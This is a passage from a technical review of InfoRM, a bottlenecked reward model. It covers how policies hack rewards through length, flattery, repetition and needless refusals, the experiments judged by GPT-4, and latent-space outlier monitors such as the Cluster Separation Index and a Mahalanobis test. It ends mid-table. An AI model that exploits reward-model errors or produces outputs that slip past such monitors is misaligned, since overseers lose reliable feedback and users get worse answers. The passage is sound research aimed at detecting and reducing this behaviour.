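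When the reading of correctness is only 70% accurate, the same penalty makes the problem worse. A network limited to one bit does best to record length, because length predicts the label better than the reading does. The points a policy earns for seeming more correct fall from 0.55 under the standard reward model to 0, and the points for length rise slightly. When the reading is 80% accurate, it predicts the label as well as length does, and above that the network does better to record the reading.

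The table covers only complete records, but an ideal bottleneck could also use noisy ones. With the 70% reading, it would keep a little information about correctness. At β = 0.1, it would still follow length in about nine out of ten pairs where length and correctness conflict.

How much a bottleneck reduces a reward model's reliance on length may therefore vary by topic. A language model can probably recognise a rude letter to a professor more reliably than a subtle error in a proof, so compression is more likely to remove length from its judgment of the letter than of the proof.

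### Features that sway the annotators

Flattery is harder to remove because it directly affects the labels. Suppose that annotators who compare two equally correct answers choose the more flattering one 70% of the time. Knowing which answer is more flattering then provides 0.12 bits of information about each label, while correctness provides none. Keeping a complete record of which answer is more flattering therefore improves the objective whenever β is below 0.12. A higher β would remove flattery, but it would also remove any good quality, such as a clear explanation, that sways annotators equally often.

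This difficulty can also arise without compression. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) observes that if every annotator relies on a spurious factor, nobody can use the labels to distinguish it from a real one. The paper proves that a learner can isolate the real factors if it has either a measured stand-in for the spurious factor, such as answer length, or a set of annotators who all respond to the real factors but have no spurious factor in common. The proof for the second case also assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the factors. InfoRM's training uses neither kind of information.

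### When a bottleneck is enough

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a bottleneck removes spurious features. The training data come from several *environments*, datasets in which the spurious features may relate to the label differently. For preference data, these could be sets of answers from different sources, where length predicts quality better in some sets than in others. An *invariant* feature predicts the label the same way in every environment. The aim is a predictor that performs well even in the worst environment, including environments not seen in training.

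The simplest example is a version of telling cows from camels. The animal's shape determines the label, and the background usually matches it. A classifier that gives more weight to shape than to background makes no mistakes in training, so it can still rely partly on the background, no matter how many environments the data cover. But recording both features takes more information than recording one, and only shape predicts the label perfectly, so the bottleneck selects shape.

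They also give an example where the bottleneck selects the wrong feature. Two invariant features together determine the label, but noise flips some labels, and a spurious feature matches the resulting labels more closely than the invariant features do. If the noise flips 20% of labels and the spurious feature disagrees with the final label in 10% of cases, the invariant features give 0.28 bits of information about the label and the spurious feature gives 0.53. Recording the two invariant features separately takes 2 bits, compared with 1 for the spurious feature. Even if the encoder merged the invariant features into a one-bit prediction, the spurious feature would still predict the label better.

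Comparing several environments can reveal the mistake. If the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 5% of cases in one environment and 15% in another, the best prediction from that feature differs between the two. The invariant features are right 80% of the time in both. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) uses this difference by searching for a representation for which the same predictor is best in every environment. IRM can't do this with a single pooled dataset, because it has no separate environments to compare.

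Ahuja and colleagues prove general versions of both results for linear models. They call the invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. For linear classification with fully informative features, a bottleneck alone is enough, while ordinary training and IRM can fail. The proof requires that the invariant features leave a gap between the two classes, and that every value they take in new environments also appeared in training.

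If the spurious features carry extra information about the label, IRM succeeds but a bottleneck alone fails, according to the corresponding theorem for linear regression. The theorem assumes more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, which would mean more than 8,192 environments for the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of Llama 2 7B. Fewer may be enough in practice, but preference datasets are rarely divided into even a few. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining IRM with a bottleneck when nobody knows which assumption holds, because the combination succeeds under both theorems.

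The example of correctness and length can fall on either side of this division, depending on whether the feature is correctness itself or the network's noisy estimate of it. Correctness is fully informative because the annotators ignore length and make mistakes at random, but the estimate is not, because length still helps predict the label once the estimate is known. Flattery may count as invariant if annotators in every environment respond to it in the same way, and IRM would then keep it too.

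The experimental results mostly matched the theory. The table shows test accuracy on images whose spurious features, such as color or background, changed between training and testing.

| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, label depends only on the digit | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored digits, color adds information about the label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
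| Terra Incognita (animals) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Where color added information about the label, the bottleneck alone still improved accuracy by 33 percentage points, a larger gain than there was reason to expect from the theory, but its accuracy remained well below IRM's. Combining the two methods was not always the safest choice. On one synthetic task with six environments, where a bottleneck should help according to the theory, the bottleneck alone had an error rate of 2%, while the combination had an error rate of 43%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning for cases like these.

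They also show that a bottleneck can speed up learning. In the version of the cow and camel problem with two binary features, ordinary gradient descent stops using the background only very slowly. When a bottlenecked classifier has reduced the weight on the background to 0.1% of the weight on shape, the ratio for an ordinary classifier is still at least 9%. Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM for only one pass over the data, so a similar effect might help it even where a standard reward model would eventually find the right features.

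Applying these results to InfoRM is risky for two reasons. First, Ahuja and colleagues penalized the variance of the classifier's output, which is a simpler bottleneck than InfoRM's variational one. A variational bottleneck did worse in the toy problem of Korshunova and colleagues, where it kept using a spurious feature even though another feature always matched the label. Second, the guarantees fail if the invariant features take values not seen in training, because many decision boundaries can fit the training data and disagree elsewhere. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in that case. Reinforcement learning may well produce such values, since the policy can write answers better or worse than any in the preference data.

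### The dispute over compression and generalization

Part of the appeal of a bottleneck comes from a theory that deep networks generalize well because they compress their inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and estimated how much information each layer kept. The layers gained information about the labels in a short first phase, then lost information about the inputs in a much longer one. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network on small samples of data, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

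In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) concluded that none of this holds in general. Compression appeared with the tanh activation function, which levels off at both ends, but not with the more common ReLU, which does not level off for positive inputs. The ReLU networks still generalized well. Compression also appeared when the researchers used the whole dataset for every update, so the randomness of small samples could not be the cause.

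The measurements are open to question. As explained earlier, the true information about the input cannot fall during training in a network without noise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained falling values by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the apparent compression in tanh networks to randomness added by this kind of measurement rather than to a real loss of information.

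Some evidence supports the theory. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used improved estimates in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* and found compression with other activation functions too, although its extent varied greatly with the network's initial weights. Only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalization. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), stronger compression was associated with better validation accuracy in some experiments and worse accuracy in others, and both relationships were often substantial.

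InfoRM avoids the measurement part of this dispute because it adds real noise and penalizes information directly. It also compresses the layer just before the score, where Chelombiev and colleagues found the positive correlation. But the mixed results give no general reason to expect a smaller I(X; S) to improve a reward model. Saxe and colleagues even found that networks can discard information irrelevant to the task while the total information about the input rises. A bottleneck penalizes that total, which can therefore be a poor measure of how much irrelevant information remains.

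### What InfoRM's generalization theorem covers

The theorem that Miao and colleagues cite in support of InfoRM guarantees less than it may seem to, even if its formula is corrected. The logarithm of I(X; S) in the printed limit may be a misprint for I(X; S) itself, because the looser version has the logarithm of the number of values of S in the same place, which is the usual upper limit on I(X; S). Without the extra logarithm, the limit is √(2σ² · I(X; S)/n) times a factor that depends on the network's layers, where n is the number of training examples and σ describes how widely the loss varies. With σ and that factor both set to 1, a model trained on 100,000 examples would have a limit of 0.083 nats if S held 500 bits and 0.008 nats if S held 5 bits. This difference is modest compared with the 0.69 nats that a reward model loses by guessing.

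A larger problem is that the theorem applies only to the training distribution. In the example above, a reward model that scores only length has a loss of 0.83 bits on both the training pairs and new pairs from the same source, so its generalization gap is zero. If reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers until length has no relation to correctness, the loss rises to 1.19 bits, which is worse than guessing, even though the theorem still holds.

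### Rare features that matter

A bottleneck can also remove something useful. Suppose that a feature settles the label in 1% of pairs, and that the other labels are coin flips as far as the network can tell. The feature might be a dangerous drug interaction that one of two medical answers fails to mention. On average it adds 0.01 bits per pair. To carry it in full, S must record whether the feature is present and, if so, which answer it favors, which costs

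0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 · log₂(200) ≈ 0.09 bits.

A complete record of the feature that always decides the label when it appears is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.01/0.09, or 0.11. A complete record of length in the earlier example is worthwhile up to 0.17. At β = 0.15, an ideal bottleneck choosing between complete records would therefore keep length and drop the deciding feature.

This calculation is idealized, and its β is not comparable with InfoRM's, because InfoRM penalizes an upper bound that can exceed the true information and adds the penalties for two separately encoded answers. The risk of losing a useful feature grows only slowly as the feature gets rarer, because rare events take little information to record. A feature that decides 0.1% of pairs would still be worth recording at β below 0.08.

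The loss may be even smaller if the other labels are predictable. S then already contains a verdict on most pairs, and the encoder can reverse it in the rare dangerous cases while adding almost no information to S. S needs more information if the reward model must score a dangerous omission much lower than a clumsy sentence, because S must then distinguish the two. This distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of a score affects what the policy learns.

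A standard reward model also gives little weight to rare cases, because its loss counts every pair equally, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. Learning a rare feature still always lowers that loss a little, but with a bottleneck it can raise the total loss. If a reward model doesn't account for drug interactions, it won't reward the policy for mentioning them, yet its accuracy on held-out pairs would hardly change.

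Minority preferences sometimes raise a similar problem. Suppose 10% of users want short answers and their prompts make this clear. An encoder can use the prompt to record a single score for how well each answer suits the user, so compression need not favor the majority. If the prompts do not show who is asking, even a standard reward model will follow the majority. The bottleneck does particular harm when a minority cares about something that makes no difference to anyone else. For example, blind users may need a description of a chart that other users never notice, and this description then behaves like the rare feature above.

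Ng and colleagues' method for diverse annotators would also lose such a preference. It keeps the factors that all annotators share, so it would discard a legitimate concern that only some of them have.

### The case for removing noise alone

Even if a bottleneck removed only features unrelated to the labels, it might make reinforcement learning more stable. A policy searches for high-scoring answers, and a single answer can combine many small errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model scored each of the 57 chance features above separately, based on its record in the sample, so that each was worth at least 0.41 points. A policy that added all the lucky features and avoided all the unlucky ones could gain 23 points, compared with 2.2 points for being more correct. If the bottleneck left only two such features, the gain would be about 1.3 points. Fitting all the features together would give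 them smaller weights, but a policy could still combine their effects.

A simulation by Miao and colleagues fits this argument. They used a large reward model to label pairs of answers, deliberately reversed 25% of the labels, and trained smaller reward models on the result. Training a policy on the standard reward model became much less stable with the reversed labels and led to marked overoptimization, while training on InfoRM remained stable. This tests resistance to label noise, however, and InfoRM could resist noise without filtering out length or flattery.

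Noise also makes β harder to choose, because it makes real features less predictive of the label. With 25% of the labels reversed in the example of correctness and length, correctness would give only 0.12 bits about the label instead of 0.53. At β = 0.15, the penalty for keeping a complete record of correctness would then exceed the benefit. Developers with noisy labels therefore have the most to gain from a bottleneck, but they can't raise β as far before it removes features they want to keep.

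Simpler methods may provide some of the same stability. Chelombiev and colleagues found that *L2 regularization*, a penalty on large weights, significantly increased compression while preventing overfitting. Developers can apply it to a standard reward model without adding a latent vector.

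## Do bottlenecked reward models reduce reward hacking in experiments?

In Miao and colleagues' published experiments, policies trained on InfoRM usually write better answers than policies trained on a standard reward model, and the quality of their answers falls less as training continues. The advantage is clearest when the standard model is used without a KL penalty. When the penalty is added, InfoRM loses some comparisons on safety prompts.

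### A simulation with a known gold reward

The 2024 simulation used the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. The gold reward model started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2, and was trained on 20,000 preference pairs. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. After supervised fine-tuning, it wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Miao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on these labels, then trained the policy on another 20,000 prompts. One version used the gold model's labels unchanged, and the other reversed 25% of them, as mentioned earlier, to imitate annotators who often disagree.

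With the largest standard proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising, whether or not the data included mislabelled pairs. The result with correct labels is more informative because InfoRM's advantage there cannot come from ignoring mislabelled pairs.

Miao and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths on the standard proxy with the reversed labels. Stronger penalties made training more stable at first, but those above 0.001 clearly lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM did better than the standard proxy at every strength.

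The bottleneck also seems to add to the benefit of a larger reward model. InfoRM's final gold reward rose with the size of the proxy, and the bottleneck improved results beyond what a larger standard model achieved. In another test, Miao and colleagues trained the policy on prompts from Flan, a collection of tasks outside the reward models' training data. The policy deteriorated significantly with the standard proxy but stayed relatively stable with InfoRM. Both tests used reversed labels, so part of the benefit may come from resistance to label noise.

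The simulation provides little evidence about features that sway annotators. The gold model replaces human judgment, so a proxy that copies its biases counts as accurate. The labels were presumably reversed at random, and no simulated annotator favored flattery.

### The 2024 comparisons judged by GPT-4

Human preference data has no gold reward to plot, so Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which of two policies gave the better answer. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Miao and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B and trained the reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained separate models to summarize Reddit posts.

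Two of the methods compared with InfoRM use several reward models. An *ensemble* scores each answer with all of them and combines the scores, in this case by averaging them and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models. WARM, a version of *weight averaging*, averages the parameters of several reward models into one.

The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost. The rest were ties. AlpacaFarm is a set of general prompts from outside the Anthropic data.

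| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

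The policy trained on the standard reward model without a KL penalty was a weak baseline. On the two Anthropic test sets, InfoRM's policy beat this baseline about as clearly as it beat the SFT model, which had no reinforcement learning, so training on the standard reward model had apparently achieved little by the end. The KL-penalised policy, the ensemble and WARM are therefore more useful comparisons. WARM came closest to InfoRM and practically tied with it on AlpacaFarm.

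InfoRM also worked when combined with the other methods. When Miao and colleagues applied weight averaging to bottlenecked reward models, the resulting policy beat the one trained with ordinary WARM by 37.9% to 21.1% on AlpacaFarm and by 67.9% to 7.9% on harmlessness. This suggests that the bottleneck and weight averaging remove at least some different errors.

Poor tuning of the baselines cannot easily explain these results. Miao and colleagues tried three learning rates for the standard reward model and for WARM, and five strengths of the KL penalty. The table above uses the best setting for each method, and InfoRM won more often than it lost at every setting they published. The standard model did worse with a learning rate a fifth as large, losing to InfoRM 64.1% to 11.8% on helpfulness, so changing the policy more slowly did not give the same benefit. They published no settings for the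 ensemble.

### Four language models in 2025

In October 2025, Miao and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained the reward models on the Anthropic data. They also added two kinds of reward model ensemble, one that uses the plain average of the scores and one that uses the lowest, and a test set of safety prompts, PKU-SafeRLHF.

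The tables compare InfoRM without a KL penalty against six opponents, using four language models and four test sets. InfoRM won more often than it lost in 92 of the 96 comparisons. Against the standard reward model without a KL penalty, it won 40.5% to 75.5% of the time and lost 5.1% to 20.1%. The four comparisons it lost were all on safety prompts against the standard reward model with a KL penalty. The next table gives InfoRM's wins and losses against that opponent.

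| Language model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 45.2 / 19.9 | 39.6 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 61.5 / 13.4 | 39.6 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 44.8 / 19.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 56.4 / 10.6 | 24.0 / 27.1 |

If a tie counts as half a win, InfoRM scored 46% on harmlessness with Qwen2.5-7B and 49% with Llama3-8B. These losses are small, but they occurred on safety prompts, which according to Miao and colleagues are more prone to reward hacking than helpfulness prompts.

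The same difference appeared over the course of training, when Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy with the SFT model at several points during reinforcement learning. Policies trained on the standard reward model got markedly worse in the later stages. With InfoRM, this decline disappeared on helpfulness prompts and AlpacaFarm. Some of it remained on harmlessness prompts, where the problem was most severe, and Miao and colleagues call this residual hacking.

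### Separating the bottleneck from the KL penalty

The KL penalty helped the standard reward model in some settings and hurt it in others. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM beat the standard model on harmlessness by 69.2% to 6.5% without the penalty, but narrowly lost with it. On helpfulness, InfoRM won by 40.5% to 20.1% without the penalty and by 63.1% to 12.1% with it. Llama2-7B showed a similar trade-off, while the penalty slightly improved the standard model's helpfulness results with the other two language models. A weaker penalty might have made the Llama models more helpful but somewhat less safe.

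The best test of the reward model itself would compare policies trained on InfoRM and on the standard reward model, both with a KL penalty. The published tables don't include this comparison, but they allow an indirect one. Miao and colleagues trained another policy on InfoRM, replacing the KL penalty with their latent-distance penalty. They compared it with two policies trained with a KL penalty, one on the standard reward model and one on InfoRM. A smaller margin of wins over losses indicates a stronger opponent.

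| Language model | Margin over standard with KL, harmlessness | Margin over InfoRM with KL, harmlessness | Margin over standard with KL, helpfulness | Margin over InfoRM with KL, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 26.7 | 5.8 | 56.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0 | 6.1 | 67.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 4.1 | 53.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.3 | 6.0 | 64.3 | 45.6 |

The standard reward model lost by more in all eight cases, and also on AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF. This suggests the bottleneck still helps when both reward models have a KL penalty, including on safety prompts, although the difference is small for Qwen2.5-7B. The inference is indirect, because GPT-4 may choose A over B and B over C without choosing A over C by a matching margin.

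InfoRM's advantage over the KL penalty also depends on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. When the extension used two helpfulness prompts for every safety prompt, InfoRM beat the standard model with a KL penalty by 44.3% to 11.4% on harmlessness. In the main 2025 experiments, which used about equal numbers of each, the lead with Llama2-7B shrank to 34.9% against 28.4%. The strength of the KL penalty may also have differed between the two settings, so the prompt mix might not explain the whole change. The extension's InfoRM figures for the two-to-one mix almost exactly match those from 2024, so they probably come from the same runs and do not count as a replication.

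### Accuracy on reward model benchmarks

The bottleneck hardly changes how well the reward model ranks held-out pairs from the Anthropic data. It improves accuracy on pairs from other sources, but often only slightly. The table compares the accuracy of the standard reward model with that of InfoRM.

| Language model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
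|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

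On the Anthropic data, only Llama3-8B's accuracy on harmlessness changed by more than half a point. If the standard reward models had lost much accuracy by learning chance patterns, InfoRM should have ranked these held-out pairs more accurately than they did. Training for only one pass over the data may already have prevented most of that loss.

A reward model can also become harder to exploit without ranking pairs any better. In the earlier example where the network judged correctness with 90% accuracy, the bottleneck cut the points for length from 0.67 to 0. This didn't change which answer ranked higher in any pair, because the network's judgment of correctness already outweighed length. But a policy could no longer raise its score by writing more. So reward models with almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs can still produce policies that differ as much as those in the GPT-4 comparisons.

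The gains on RewardBench were smaller where the standard reward model was stronger, falling from 3.8 points for Llama2-7B to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also fell as a share of the standard model's mistakes, from about 11% to 5%, so having fewer mistakes to fix does not fully explain the drop. Four language models are too few to establish a trend, and HelpSteer shows no such pattern. If the trend did continue, a bottleneck would add little to the accuracy of today's best reward models.

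RM-Bench is the most relevant of these benchmarks to spurious features because it tests how reward models handle subtle errors and differences in style. The gains there were among the smallest, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. InfoRM may still have reduced reliance on style in ways the average doesn't show, but this result provides little evidence of a large reduction.

### Do shorter answers show that the reward model ignores length?

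Miao and colleagues cite shorter answers as evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information. In 2024, they tracked average answer length during reinforcement learning on about a dozen sets of prompts. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model. The same held in the 2025 extension for Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness prompts.

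These policies also won most of the GPT-4 comparisons, so by GPT-4's judgment the shorter answers were not worse. But a policy can write shorter answers for several reasons. It may have moved less far from the SFT model, so its answers would have lengthened less even if the reward for each extra word was the same. The reward model may have stopped rewarding repetition while still favoring long answers that don't repeat themselves. Or the reward model may penalize length, as some newer ones did in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

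In the earlier example of correctness and length, a bottleneck slightly strengthened the preference for length when the network measured correctness poorly. Experiments therefore have to test whether InfoRM removes such a preference, and the policy's average length isn't enough to determine this.

The controlled test that Fein and colleagues used, with short and long versions of the same correct solution, would be more direct. The 2024 length measurements cover only InfoRM and the standard reward model. A comparison with a KL-penalised policy would also help, because the penalty should also limit how much longer answers become.

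Miao and colleagues also observed fewer refusals of harmless requests, which they illustrate with sample answers. A bottleneck could plausibly reduce excessive caution if that caution comes from the reward model relying on alarming words that add little to its predictions. As with flattery, though, the bottleneck could preserve the caution if annotators preferred cautious answers, because caution would then help predict their preferences.

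### Sensitivity to β and the size of the latent representation

InfoRM's performance depends on its settings. The 2024 paper used 128 coordinates and β = 0.1, which gave the policy its highest win rate over the SFT model on harmlessness prompts. In the extension's tests of different β values for Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, 0.1 was again best.

These tests also help explain why InfoRM works. A reward model trained with a small β has the same architecture as the recommended version, so any difference should come from the weaker information penalty or from chance variation between runs. The extension reports that with β below 0.1, the share of answers with unusual latent vectors rose sharply late in training, which Miao and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The rise did not occur at 0.1 and above. Each value of β produces a different latent space, so these shares may not be strictly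 comparable, but GPT-4's judgments also favored 0.1.

Miao and colleagues list candidate values of β that differ by factors of ten, so their results identify only a rough range for the best value. The results also come from two 7-billion-parameter language models, both based on Llama 2 and trained on the same source of preference data.

The simulation with reversed labels shows how strong the compression at β = 0.1 could be. When 25% of the labels are wrong, even a well-calibrated reward model that knows the gold ranking has an average prediction loss of 0.56 nats on new pairs, only 0.13 nats better than guessing. If the implementation sums the penalty over the coordinates, the penalty at β = 0.1 must average less than 1 bit per answer for the bottleneck to improve on guessing. If the simulation used β = 0.1 and a summed penalty, InfoRM guided the policy successfully while keeping less than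 1 bit about each answer. If it averaged the penalty or used a lower β, InfoRM could have kept far more. Measuring the penalty in the trained reward models would show which case holds.

### GPT-4 as the judge

All the comparisons of policies trained on human preferences depend on GPT-4's judgment. Miao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found its judgments close to those of humans, and they used the prompt with the highest reported agreement with people. They acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the prompt's wording affects the win rates.

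Agreement with people on average does not rule out shared biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges and found that they chose flattering answers much more often than people did. If GPT-4 has the same preference, a policy that learned to flatter could win comparisons by flattering. A preference for long answers would instead work against InfoRM, whose policies wrote shorter answers.

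Miao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify answers that showed signs of reward hacking. The instructions list severe repetition, needless caution and departures from the question. By this measure, too, training with InfoRM produced fewer hacked answers than training with the standard reward model. The instructions do not mention flattery or unjustified confidence, so an answer could use either to gain reward and still pass.

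### Chance variation and the choice of checkpoint

The tables give one figure for each comparison and do not show how results vary across repeated training runs. If a comparison used 500 prompts, the standard error of the harmlessness margin would be about 3.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2 for Llama3-8B. InfoRM's 8-point deficit with Qwen2.5-7B would be hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, but its 2-point deficit with Llama3-8B could easily be due to chance. The helpfulness margins are far too large for sampling error to explain.

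Variation between training runs may matter more. Korshunova and colleagues found that the results of some bottlenecked image classifiers varied widely with the random seed, and reinforcement learning adds more randomness. The 2025 results are consistent, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the 96 comparisons are not independent. Unless Miao and colleagues repeated the training, the comparisons involve just four InfoRM policies, and an unusually good policy would improve all 24 results for its language model.

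The margins also depend on when the policies are compared. Quality under the standard reward model fell late in training, so an earlier version of that policy would have been a stronger opponent than the final one. Comparing the best version of each policy would show whether InfoRM reaches a higher peak or mainly avoids the later decline. Both would be useful, but a developer who tests the policy regularly can already avoid some of the decline by stopping training early.

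The experiments also cover a limited range of models and data. The reward models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the 2024 paper lists testing much larger ones as future work. Nearly all tests with human labels use the same Anthropic preference data from 2022. Reward models trained on newer datasets may make fewer of the errors that InfoRM corrected, or different errors.

### Evidence from related reward models

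Other papers that use a bottleneck or InfoRM itself add some evidence. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested ensembles and WARM with Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm prompts and found that they produced far fewer hacked answers than a standard reward model, but still some. This agrees with the GPT-4 comparisons, where the ensembles and WARM were usually stronger opponents than the standard reward model without a KL penalty. The result isn't independent confirmation, because the paper shares most of its authors with InfoRM and uses InfoRM's latent space to detect hacked answers.

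Yang and colleagues, a different research group, tested CausalRM, a reward model that computes its score from a latent vector and applies the same kind of information penalty to that vector as InfoRM does. For dialogue, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT, trained reward models on the Anthropic data and used PPO, much as Miao and colleagues did. They also tested mathematical reasoning, using a maths-specialised version of Qwen2.5.

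The CausalRM paper reports more accurate rankings and better policies than with existing reward models on both tasks, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. These results show that another group could train a successful reward model with a bottleneck. But CausalRM also has components that separate out irrelevant features, so its advantage over a standard reward model does not show how much the bottleneck contributes on its own.

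## Can the compressed representation show when a policy is exploiting the reward?

During reinforcement learning, the reward score can rise because the answers are improving or because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 labels as reward hacking tend to lie far from the SFT model's answers in InfoRM's latent space, so this distance could serve as a warning sign. The evidence is good for conspicuous failures such as severe repetition but weaker for subtle exploits. Distance alone also cannot distinguish an exploit from an unusually good answer.

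### Hacked answers as outliers

To look for the pattern, Miao and colleagues trained a policy on a standard reward model, then passed its answers and the SFT model's answers through InfoRM's encoder. GPT-4 labelled each of the trained policy's answers as hacked or normal. They used InfoRM only for measurement, so developers could also use it to monitor a policy trained on a different reward model.

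In the 2024 plots, most hacked answers lay well outside the region of the SFT answers. The pattern held for 16 sets of prompts and for every value of β and number of coordinates the researchers tried. In the 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues found the same pattern with four language models and 15 sets of prompts, and the trained policies' normal answers stayed close to the SFT answers. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. It mostly keeps neighbors together but distorts larger distances, so the plots are better evidence that hacked answers form separate groups than of how far away those groups are.

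Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a standard reward model, where outliers were often normal answers. They attribute the difference to InfoRM's compression. This is plausible, because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can encode a lot about topic and wording, so an answer can be an outlier for many harmless reasons. But they compared the two models visually. A stricter comparison would reduce the standard model's hidden states to the same number of coordinates as InfoRM's and measure distances the same way in both spaces.

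### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper summarizes the outliers in one number, the *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI), in three steps.

1. Group the policy's latent vectors into clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance. Compute the center of each cluster.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from each center to the nearest SFT answer.
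3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 90 answers form a cluster whose center is 0.1 from the nearest SFT answer, and 10 form a cluster whose center is 5 away, the CSI is 90 · 0.1 + 10 · 5 = 59. Sampling twice as many answers would roughly double this sum, so CSI values are comparable only between samples of the same size.

On helpfulness prompts, the CSI of the policy trained on the standard reward model jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward model, it remained much lower throughout.

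Miao and colleagues also propose stopping training automatically when the latest change in CSI between evaluations is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. If the CSI has changed by 2 on average, a change of more than 20 ends the training. The rule can detect a sudden jump but not a steady rise, because equal changes keep the ratio at 1. It uses the absolute change, so a sharp fall would also stop training.

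The CSI may also miss scattered outliers. DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its clusters, and common implementations give them all the same label. The published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster, so it would average these points into one center. If the points lie on opposite sides of the SFT answers, that center could fall among the SFT answers and add almost nothing to the CSI. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the warning comes with some delay and that computing it requires generating answers to a set of test prompts.

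### Mahalanobis distance and the outlier test

The 2025 extension replaces the CSI with a test of each answer. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, relative to how much the group varies in that direction. For a latent vector s,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the SFT answers' latent vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

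An example with two coordinates shows why the covariance matters. Suppose the first coordinate follows length and the second follows the amount of useful detail. Among the SFT answers, both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because longer answers usually contain more detail. Then

D² = (s₁² − 1.6 · s₁s₂ + s₂²) / 0.36.

If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability p that an ordinary SFT answer would lie at least this far out. The test flags an answer if p is below 0.01. With two coordinates, p is e^(−D²/2), so the test flags answers with D² above 9.2.

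| Answer | Latent vector | Straight-line distance | D² | p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
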